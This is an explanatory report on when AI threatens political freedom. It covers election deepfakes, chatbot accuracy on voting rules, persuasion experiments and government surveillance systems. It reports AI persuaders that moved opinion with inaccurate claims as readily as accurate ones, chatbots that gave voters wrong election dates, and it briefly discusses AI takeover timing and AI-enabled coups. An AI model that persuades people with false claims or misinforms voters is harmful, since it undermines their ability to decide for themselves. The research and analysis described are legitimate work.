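# Whether AI's risks to political freedom are near-term or a few years ahead, and what that means for priorities

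## Political freedom and what "near-term" means

Political freedom is the ability of a people to govern itself. It consists of liberties, namely freedom of thought, speech, association and assembly and the rights to vote and stand for office, and of institutions, such as parliaments, courts and civil services, that act on what citizens decide. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both, because campaigns, companies and governments use it to write what people read, search records and watch public places. Many researchers think AI could seriously damage political freedom, but they disagree about when. Their timelines affect their priorities, since someone who expects the damage at the next election will work on different things from someone who expects it in the 2040s.

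### What counts as political freedom

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University with a project on AI and democratic freedoms, uses a similar definition, which covers "at least the civil and political liberties that democracies protect" and a basic right to stable and functioning democratic institutions. Requiring institutions to act on what citizens decide goes further than requiring them to function. Suppose a country holds fair elections and its courts and ministries run smoothly, but foreign banks dictate its budget. Its citizens can speak, meet and vote as they like, but whoever wins can carry out only a small part of what the voters chose, so the country has less political freedom than its elections suggest.

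Who wins an election is a separate matter from how free people are. Candidates win and lose for many reasons, and it is very hard to isolate the effect of any one. Campaigns also copy each other, so a tool that gives one party an advantage this year may well be in its rivals' hands by the next election. AI could therefore change a result without leaving anyone less free. It could also reduce freedom by deterring voters from attending opposition meetings where cameras record who is there, even if the result stays the same.

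Political freedom also differs from a country's status as a democracy. On one common test, a country is a democracy if its elections are competitive and the losers hand over power peacefully. A government can pass that test for years while it takes over the broadcasters, fills the courts with loyal judges and harasses its critics. Anyone who records damage only once a country stops counting as a democracy will therefore date the damage late, perhaps after opponents have lost the chance to stop it.

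### Three routes from AI to political freedom

AI could change what citizens believe. Self-rule requires that voters have reasonably accurate information and form their opinions without anyone covertly steering them. AI systems write persuasive messages very cheaply. Companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, could be even more persuasive, because people more readily believe someone they trust than an advertisement.

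AI could also change what the state can do to citizens. A government can collect far more recordings, messages and files than its officials have time to review. A system that watches video, transcribes speech and identifies individuals removes much of that limit. If the system can also act on its findings, the government needs fewer officials to watch people and to punish them.

The remaining route is that rulers need fewer people's cooperation as AI does more of the work that governments depend on. A president who gives an illegal order depends on officials to draft it, police to enforce it and soldiers to stand by, and any of them may refuse. Governments also depend on citizens as workers and taxpayers, which gives citizens some bargaining power even between elections.

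Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, divide the field differently. Their "epistemic" impacts match the route through belief. Their "material" impacts are attacks on democratic processes, such as overwhelming an election office or unfairly depriving people of their vote. Their "foundational" impacts include weaker accountability, surveillance, and shifts in the balance of power and wealth, so they cover most of what AI could do through state power and lost cooperation. They also see possible benefits in every class, including automated fact-checking and help for groups in finding common ground. They expect foundational impacts to be more diffuse and last longer than the others. This matters for questions of timing, because a researcher who studies mainly messages and voting systems will tend to find effects that appear early, and may miss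 the ones that take longest to repair.

How soon any of this could happen depends partly on AI agents, which carry out a long series of steps towards a goal and adjust their plans on the way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by how long the tasks they complete would take a person. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agents now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the doubling continued for two years, one week would become about a hundred. Agents are weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated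 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives two examples: METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much political work, such as guessing which general will refuse an order, looks more like those tasks than like programming, so the hundredfold figure is a poor guide to when an agent could do it.

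### Three answers to "when?"

One view is that the damage has already begun, in campaigns that use AI-made material and in states that use AI to watch their citizens. Another is that the gravest danger is some years off, when a small group might use AI to seize power without the many soldiers and officials it would once have needed, which researchers call an AI-enabled coup. A third is that citizens will lose influence over decades, without anyone seizing power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, a process called gradual disempowerment. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, want attention to move from elections to longer-term risks related to this one.

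All three answers could be right, but they are easier to compare once the terms are defined. "Near term" means within about two years of December 2026, so until about the end of 2028, which is roughly the next election cycle. "A few years ahead" means about two to ten years from now, so until about 2036. "Decades ahead" means anything later than that.

These boundaries are conventions, and other writers draw them elsewhere. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, describe a "medium term" of five to ten years, which falls within "a few years ahead" as defined here. They think researchers have neglected it. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) also argues that the medium term has received very little attention, while near-term and long-term AI have received a lot. An AI-enabled coup, if it is possible at all, may belong in the medium term. People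 who sort risks only into near-term and long-term will tend either to treat such a threat as science fiction or to predict it for next year.

### Four things that "near-term" can mean

Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote their paper because researchers on AI and society had come to see themselves as two camps, near-term and long-term, but used those words inconsistently. They cite a careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Because the guide defines near-term issues by date but long-term issues by the state of the technology, a threat from today's technology that takes thirty years to do its damage fits neither definition well.

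They separate four dimensions. Capabilities concerns whether an issue arises from current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future. Certainty ranges from issues that people understand fairly well to speculative ones. Extremity concerns the scale of impacts. Some researchers study impacts of every size, while others prioritize those that may be particularly large.

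Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree, but only the first two concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons people have for choosing one topic over another. These reasons conflict, since the largest possible harms are often the ones we know least about, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict causes much of the disagreement between the camps. If so, much of the apparent dispute over dates is about how much speculation to accept when the stakes are high.

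Their example of such a confusion is from 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The same confusion can easily arise over political freedom. A person who calls gradual disempowerment "decades away" may mean that it is unlikely, that it is unimportant, or that nothing can be done about it now, and each claim needs a different reply.

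Separating capabilities from impacts also draws attention to the long-term impacts of current AI, which have been neglected. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from existing algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, and what will result from data-hungry applications changing privacy norms. They also mention the possibility of "a threat to democracy with long-lasting consequences", but leave open whether there is good reason to expect one.

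The scheme needs two adjustments for this report. First, in 2020 it was fairly safe to assume that an issue which needed much more advanced AI was also distant in time. That assumption is weaker with agents improving at the rate METR reports, and a threat that today's systems could not carry out may still be near-term. Second, Prunkl and Whittlestone list "how long-lasting the consequences of an issue are likely to be" among the things that people mix up, but they do not give duration its own dimension. As a result, a harm that begins this year and continues for a century falls at both ends of their impacts scale.

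Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected. In their view, people who care mainly about the long term should look at the short term, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. People who care mainly about the short term could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. In the case of political freedom, for example, legislators may pass a law on police data because of complaints about the present police force, and that law will still bind a later government that has much better AI.

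*Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on how the camps could agree on policy, adds that near-term issues affect how vulnerable a society is to later dangers. They can increase turbulence or lock in unhelpful ways of thinking about AI. The paper also lists surveillance, job automation and military uses among the effects likely to become more disruptive as AI improves. This is an argument about mechanisms, and the strength of the link will differ from case to case. For instance, a labelling rule for campaign videos would not obviously help prevent a coup.

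The camps still rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by subject keywords, so their results are good evidence that the two communities are separate, but weaker evidence that their members disagree about when AI's risks will arrive.

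### The several dates of a threat

A single date is not enough to describe a threat to political freedom, because a harm can start now and last a century. At least four dates matter. The first is when the harm begins, meaning that somebody first loses a liberty or an institution first stops acting on what citizens decided. The second is when the harm is worst. The third is lock-in, when people living under a political change can no longer undo it because they cannot vote it out, challenge it in court or organise against it. The fourth is the last useful date, after which work on the threat can no longer prevent it.

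The idea behind the last useful date comes from discussions of a different danger, AI systems taking control from humans altogether. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that people who plan their careers around that danger should ask when they will lose the ability to reduce the risk by much, rather than when AI will hold power, which might be years later. In one of his political examples, AI might become very good at persuasion while remaining unimpressive at everything else, and public debate might then become so tribal that no government could be convinced to take AI risk seriously. Kokotajlo also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who advises concentrating on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than on the time of the event.

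The last useful date to start work on a protective measure depends on when the measure has to be working and on its lead time, the time from starting work until it takes effect.

last useful date = date by which the measure must work − lead time

Suppose that from 2034 a government could rule without the consent of its soldiers, and that it takes six years to pass a law on military AI, recruit inspectors and apply the law to equipment in service. Work on the law would then have to start by 2028, so the last useful date for starting is near-term even though the harm is a few years ahead. If the process took two years, people could wait until 2032, when they would know much more about the technology. Each measure has its own last useful date, and the date for the threat as a whole is the latest among the measures that would work. In practice, that may be the date for an emergency measure that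 nobody has tried.

The four dates can come in different orders. For example, a government may quietly lock in its position by taking over the election commission and turn to harsher repression only years later. For anyone deciding what to do, it matters most whether the first harm comes before the last useful date. If it does, it serves as a warning, and people can wait for evidence and still act in time. Otherwise, they have to act on argument and forecasts alone.

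This is a political version of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is young and hard to change once they are obvious. Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* applies the dilemma to AI and proposes, as a compromise, studying applications and impacts 5 to 15 years ahead. These are close enough to current trends that people can prepare for them, and the impacts may not yet be entrenched. The compromise seems sensible for research in general. It helps less with a threat that people can usefully act on only until 2028, because they would have to start before the study was finished.

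Exact dates can also mislead. Kokotajlo grants that influence over the future might not disappear on one day, and that a gradual loss may have begun years ago. For a slow threat, the last useful date stands for a period in which the same effort achieves less each year. Estimates also become less reliable the further ahead they reach. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "technological horizon" for the limit of the futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI and institutions, and estimates beyond it may be of very little use.

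### Four cases

Four examples show how far the measures can separate. The placings in the table are rough judgments, and the reasons for them follow.

| Case | AI it needs | First harm | Worst harm | Lock-in | Last useful date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made election advert | Exists | Near term | Near term | Unlikely from adverts alone | Shortly before each election |
| Police face-recognition network | Exists | Already here | A few years ahead, under an abusive government | A few years ahead | Near term |
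| Army run largely by AI | More advanced than today's | A few years ahead | Almost at once after the first | At about the same time | Possibly near term |
| News from chatbots | Exists | Near term, but hard to detect | Decades ahead | Decades ahead | Unclear, perhaps a few years ahead |

The election advert is near-term on almost every measure. The software exists, the next election is close, and researchers can test an advert on volunteers in a randomised trial. Summerfield and colleagues collected such trials for political messages in general. In one, messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, raised support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4% on average. Three studies tested whether tailoring messages to the individual made them more persuasive, and none found a significant difference. The models used in these studies are now old, and newer ones may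 do better.

The advert ranks low on extremity because opponents can answer it and voters get another chance. A country that misses the last useful date to prepare for one election can still prepare for the next. Only lock-in is distant, since it would take a winner who used the office to rewrite the election rules, and the advert would then be one small cause among many. Voters might also gradually stop believing genuine recordings after enough convincing fakes, which a trial of a single advert could not detect.

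A police face-recognition network can do harm without any further advance in AI. The first harm occurs as soon as somebody stays away from a demonstration for fear that the police will learn their name. The worst harm depends on politics. A fairly lawful government may install the cameras to find thieves, and a successor could use them to list everyone who went to an opposition rally. By then AI agents may be able to compare the footage with phone records and private messages, which would otherwise take a large staff of analysts. Engineers know roughly what the cameras can do, but the worst harm is still speculative because nobody knows who will be in office in 2034.

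A rule that makes the police delete images of people who are not suspects would leave an abusive government without most of the archive, but only if the rule is in force and the police obey it before that government takes power. The rule is therefore needed well before the worst harm could occur. In this case there is at least a warning, because complaints about smaller abuses come first.

An army run largely by AI would need systems much more reliable than those of 2026, particularly on questions of judgment. This risk is uncertain, but the harm would be about as extreme as possible. The first harm might be the coup itself, and because soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd are among the last checks on a ruler, the ruler's power could be locked in within days. People would learn little from small failures beforehand. The deadline for preventing this may be near, because armed forces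 buy equipment over many years, and planners settle early whose orders a system will accept and who can switch it off.

A sceptic would object that rules written in 2027 will not fit the AI systems of 2034. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a well-known version of this objection from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The objection is stronger against detailed technical standards than against a rule that no single person may command the whole system, because that rule does not depend on how the system works.

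The risk from chatbots as a source of news is the hardest to put a date on. People can already ask a chatbot what happened in parliament yesterday, so both the capability and its use are near-term. Summerfield and colleagues point out that even weak political biases could shift the distribution of beliefs when so many people use the same few models. The evidence of bias is mixed. On multiple-choice questionnaires, some models leaned libertarian and progressive after certain kinds of training, but in ordinary conversation chatbots usually gave balanced answers. Conversation with a chatbot can change minds. In one study, three rounds of discussion with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, and the effect could last two months. That was a benefit, but a company or a government could use the same ability for other aims.

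Damage of this sort would probably come as a small shift each year across a whole population, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. It is therefore hard to be certain about the damage, even though the technology is familiar, and how extreme it becomes depends on how few companies end up supplying the answers. Lock-in might come less from the chatbots than from the loss of experienced reporters. If readers stop visiting newspapers because a chatbot summarises the articles, the newspapers lose the income that pays their reporters, and a country cannot quickly replace experienced reporters who leave the trade. The last useful date for acting could then pass while surveys still show that voters are well informed, because the chatbots would still be summarising newspapers that have not yet closed.

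## What AI has done to elections so far

Elections are the one area where people's forecasts about AI and political freedom came with dates, so they can now be checked. In 2023 researchers and journalists warned that AI would damage democracy almost at once, and many pointed to the 2024 US presidential election. Two American election cycles have passed since then. Researchers have counted AI-made adverts, tested chatbots on voting rules and measured how far a conversation with AI can change someone's mind, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether the damage has already begun.

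### What people predicted in 2023

Less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the political scientists Kreps and Kriner (2023) called its potential consequences for democracy "immediate and severe" in *How AI Threatens Democracy*. They described three ways it could do harm. Legislators who read letters and emails to learn what voters care about could misjudge what the public wants, because AI can write such messages in enormous numbers. Masses of meaningless or false material could cause voters to lose track of what officials do. And people might protect themselves from deception by believing nothing, then fall back on party loyalty, which would deepen polarisation.

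Commentators expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned that campaigns and foreign governments could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) and fabricated evidence of fraud. In a poll that PBS cited early in 2024, most American adults also feared that AI would increase the spread of false information during that year's elections.

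Kreps and Kriner's three mechanisms concern what legislators and voters know and whom they trust, not who wins, so an election result alone cannot refute them. The warning about a flood of deepfakes is easier to check, although the forecasters did not say how many fakes would count as a flood.

### The 2024 elections

Attempts to interfere in elections with AI began early. In January 2024, automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, but the expected flood of such attempts did not follow.

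In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-made presenters to avoid government retaliation. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by ordinary editing or by putting a false caption on a real picture. The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, so it is weak evidence about fakes that circulated in private messages. Still, journalists would have been unlikely to miss fakes on the scale that people had warned about.

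Chatbots were unreliable sources of election information in 2024. The journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson asked five leading models about voter registration and similar topics. Half of the answers were inaccurate, according to Fast Company, and the researchers rated more than a third as incomplete or harmful. Researchers at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily until the November vote and collected more than 16 million answers, Fortune (2025) reported. These studies show what answers voters would have received from chatbots but not how many voters asked, and only about a third of American adults used chatbots at all in 2024.

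### Adverts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in their adverts two years later. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, looks for AI-made adverts by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having staff check for deepfakes and other signs of AI. Its spending totals, based on estimates by the media-tracking company AdImpact, rose quickly during 2026.

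| Date of count | AI-made adverts found | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | Not reported | About $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| After the vote | Not reported | $187 million |

The May and September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count is from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the Wesleyan project's comparison with 2024 is from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The final total is from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

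All of these figures are probably too low. The federal government and many states don't require AI-made adverts to be labelled, and Michael Franz, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. However, the figures also exaggerate AI's effect on spending, because they measure what sponsors paid to show the adverts, and sponsors without AI would probably have spent much of that money showing ordinary ones. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that AdImpact put all campaign advertising at more than $10 billion in October, so the AI-made adverts that Wesleyan found account for less than 2% of the total.

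It is also unclear how many viewers the adverts deceived. In September 69% of them carried no AI disclaimer, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the share above 70% in October. But many showed scenes that few people would take for real. Dale Leal describes one in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis and then draws himself in crayon, wearing a crown. The advert quotes Talarico's real statements, and a notice about AI appears after twenty seconds. It works much like a newspaper cartoon, but is more lifelike. Another advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". A viewer who was only half-watching could easily get a false impression of him from it.

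About 90% of the AI-made adverts came from groups on the Republican side, and Republicans lost heavily in November. Talarico won despite being among the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes. The natural interpretation is the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results rule out an effect large enough to overcome everything else in the campaign, but not a small one, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the adverts, and a party that expects to lose may be more willing to try an unproven tool.

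### What chatbots told voters

About half of American adults used chatbots by June 2026, according to a Pew survey cited in the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*. In a survey of voters quoted by Xinhua, one in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already read election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source.

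Several groups checked chatbots' answers, but their error rates vary widely because they used different questions and marking standards. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and the researchers thought 12% could seriously mislead someone trying to vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Forum AI asked four chatbots about the news in general and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

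These rates are lower than in 2024, when Angwin and Nelson found half of answers inaccurate. The studies' methods differ too much to show exactly how much accuracy has improved, but it probably has. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to rely on an internet search instead of AI, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He also asked what voters would do otherwise, since few will spend hours at the county clerk's office.

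A chatbot's wrong answer about an election deadline is AI's most direct harm to political freedom in elections so far, because a person who believes it may lose their vote, regardless of who wins. A link to the state's own election website would protect voters who follow it, but fewer than half of the nearly 1,000 answers that the States United Democracy Center collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search directed the voter there. None of these tests counted people who missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place, so the size of the harm is unknown.

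Chatbots handled conspiracy theories better than many people had feared. Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, confronted popular chatbots with common falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The chatbots consistently pushed back, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with a search engine. But most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves, and in follow-up tests in October some still produced fake election images on request.

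### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Factual accuracy matters less if AI can talk people into things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled humans, with four experiments and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Software paired them at random with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

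The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

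The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Opinions moved more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This is worrying for self-rule because participants could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims.

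Studies of persuasion about candidates rather than policies find smaller but still notable effects. In one experiment during the 2024 campaign, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, which AEI describes as about four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, Smithsonian magazine reports, and repeats of the experiment in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign adverts did, based on 19,145 participants.

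In all these experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade, and people spent several minutes on a topic the researchers had picked. Chatbots in everyday use usually have no such instructions, and this seems to matter a great deal. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models with explicit instructions to argue for a side had a large effect on people's answers, while models that only gave information had no detectable effect.

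This result is somewhat reassuring about the risk that a chatbot's own political leanings could quietly tilt an election, but a company could still instruct its chatbot to take a side. These experiments also can't show what happens when a chatbot is someone's main source of news for ten years, which bears on the argument about slow loss of influence.

### Why these effects do not turn directly into votes

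A change in attitude doesn't always change a vote. Someone who raises their rating of a candidate from 20 to 30 can still vote for the opponent. People may also change their minds without acting on it. In the experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to an AI led more people to take actions such as signing petitions, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

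There are three further reasons why chatbots persuade fewer people in elections than in experiments. The first is that fewer people use them to discuss politics with a campaign. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments ensure that people receive the message by paying them to take part. A campaign has to find voters who will spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot, and undecided voters are often the people who care least about politics.

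Opponents also respond. If both parties have the same tools, much of what one gains the other takes back.

The effect fades over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared.

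A rough calculation shows how much these losses matter. For each campaign,

votes gained = voters reached × share who switch × share of switches that last until polling day

Suppose one party in a state with a million voters holds AI conversations with 5% of them, 4% of those voters switch sides, and 40% of the switches last. The party gains 800 votes. If its rival reaches 3% of voters with equal success, the rival gains 480, which leaves the first party with a net gain of 320. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 640 votes, or 0.06 percentage points.

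That could still settle a very close race, such as Florida's in 2000, which decided the presidential election by 537 votes. But many other things, including the weather, can tip an election that close. The effect is larger when only one side has the tools. If that side reached half the electorate and nobody countered it, the same assumptions would give it 8,000 votes and change the margin by 1.6 points, enough to decide many ordinary contests. Reach and unequal access therefore matter more than small further gains in persuasiveness.

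### Was the alarm wrong, or early?

One reading of the record is that the alarm about AI in elections was wrong. Voters have limited attention and settled loyalties, and AI doesn't change either. In earlier experiments that *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* uses as a benchmark, ordinary campaign adverts moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. If adverts do so little, cheaper ones will not do much either. Spending on AI-made adverts grew more than three-thousandfold in two years, and the side that spent most lost.

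The alarm may instead have been early. Republican strategists told Javaid (2026) that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* adds that the data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help them aim future adverts at very narrow audiences. More importantly, most of the money in 2026 went on adverts, while the strongest experimental results are for conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. If that becomes normal by 2028, the midterms will have been a test of adverts, the weaker tool.

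The small effects may be partly due to safeguards, which complicates both readings. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now draws on voting information that a partner organisation compiles with state and local officials. OpenAI also stopped an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed notes that the stories were good enough for legitimate outlets to publish, so an undetected operation might have lasted much longer. But safeguards can't explain why deepfake adverts achieved so little, since sponsors made and broadcast hundreds of them without much hindrance.

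The evidence so far favours "wrong" for adverts and leaves the question open for conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the midterms also saw basic questions about effectiveness as unsettled. A campaign that plans to send AI-written texts could provide better evidence by choosing at random which neighbourhoods receive them, so that researchers could compare the official vote counts. The results would reflect how many voters saw the texts, what opposing campaigns did and how much the effect faded, which no survey experiment can capture all at once. Researchers could also test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether the tenth has almost no effect.

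The two readings imply different results for 2028. If the alarm was right but early, the effect per neighbourhood should grow as more voters talk to AI about politics, and it should be largest where only one side uses AI. If reach grows tenfold and such trials still show effects no larger than ordinary leaflets have, the alarm was wrong. People who now move the forecast to 2028 should say in advance which result would change their minds, so that they can't simply move it again to 2032.

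### Doubt about genuine evidence

Some critics would say that all this measures the wrong thing, because the main harm of deepfakes is that people stop believing genuine recordings, and politicians can then dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a genuine photograph of a Harris rally in Detroit. He could make that claim without a deepfake because voters knew that deepfakes existed.

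Kreps and Kriner were warning of this kind of harm when they wrote that people might come to believe nothing. Neither counting adverts nor looking at election results can test that warning. The harm need not favour either party, so it could grow for years without affecting who wins. It would still weaken self-rule, because voters can't punish a minister for taking a bribe if half of them think the video of it is fake. The Brennan Center found that most chatbots fail to recognise AI-made media, which makes the problem harder, since a voter who is unsure about a clip may well ask a chatbot.

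The objection is a good one, but it needs its own evidence. Researchers could show people the same kinds of genuine recordings every year and see whether belief in them falls. They could also record how often politicians call real evidence fake, and whether those politicians keep more support than those who just deny the charge. Even a clear fall in belief would be hard to attribute to AI, because trust in the news was declining in the United States long before ChatGPT. Some of the doubt may come from warnings about AI. Most Americans expected AI to spread falsehoods before the 2024 campaign had properly started, when very few could have seen a political deepfake.

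## Surveillance and repression by governments today

The case that AI is already damaging political freedom is stronger for policing than for election campaigns. Police have used AI to find protesters and to monitor an ethnic minority, and some of the people they identified were detained. No deepfake advert has done comparable harm. If AI is responsible for the harm from policing, some of its damage to political freedom has already happened. It is unclear how much of that harm AI caused and how likely similar harm is in other countries.

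### Why surveillance used to need so many people

Before AI, a government needed an enormous staff to read most of what it collected about its citizens. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full-time in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and had even more part-time informers. Few governments could afford a staff that large, so most records went unread.

Suppose a ministry has 1,000 analysts who can each read 50 people's files a day, for a total of 50,000. If software reads every file first and passes on only one in twenty, the same analysts can cover a million people a day. But the software will make mistakes. If only 1,000 of the 50,000 people it flags have done anything that interests the ministry, the other 49,000 are false alarms. AI therefore saves the most labour for governments that care least about arresting the wrong people, because they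 can skip having analysts check each case.

### Which parts are automated

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined how six governments' systems work in practice. They sought a range of political regimes and chose systems that credibly used machine learning or similar methods, served surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and had enough public documentation in English. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, using sources such as audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and journalists' investigations.

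| System | Where | What the software does | What people do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reads vehicle number plates | Police search the records | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Looks for suspects' faces in the street | Police choose when and how to use it | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for possible fraud | City officials ran and tested it | Dismantled |
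| Lavender | Gaza | Recommended people as military targets | Israeli analysts approved the targets | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Combines camera and personal data, and applies rules for detention | Officials report on residents and detain them | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro | Recognises passengers' faces | Police detain people it identifies | Expanding |

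Recognising people and searching records are the most automated parts of government surveillance, while deciding what counts as suspicious is much less automated. China's IJOP surveillance system takes in biometric, medical, location and phone data on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and some of its cameras run software that tries to detect Uyghur faces. But Sania and colleagues report that simple rules written by officials, not machine-learning predictions, determine whom the police detain. Officials can list a donation to a mosque as suspicious, for example. Police officers still have to make the arrests.

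Language models and AI agents could take over more of this work. All six systems were running before agents became good at long tasks, so they are poor evidence of what a government could do with the AI of 2026.
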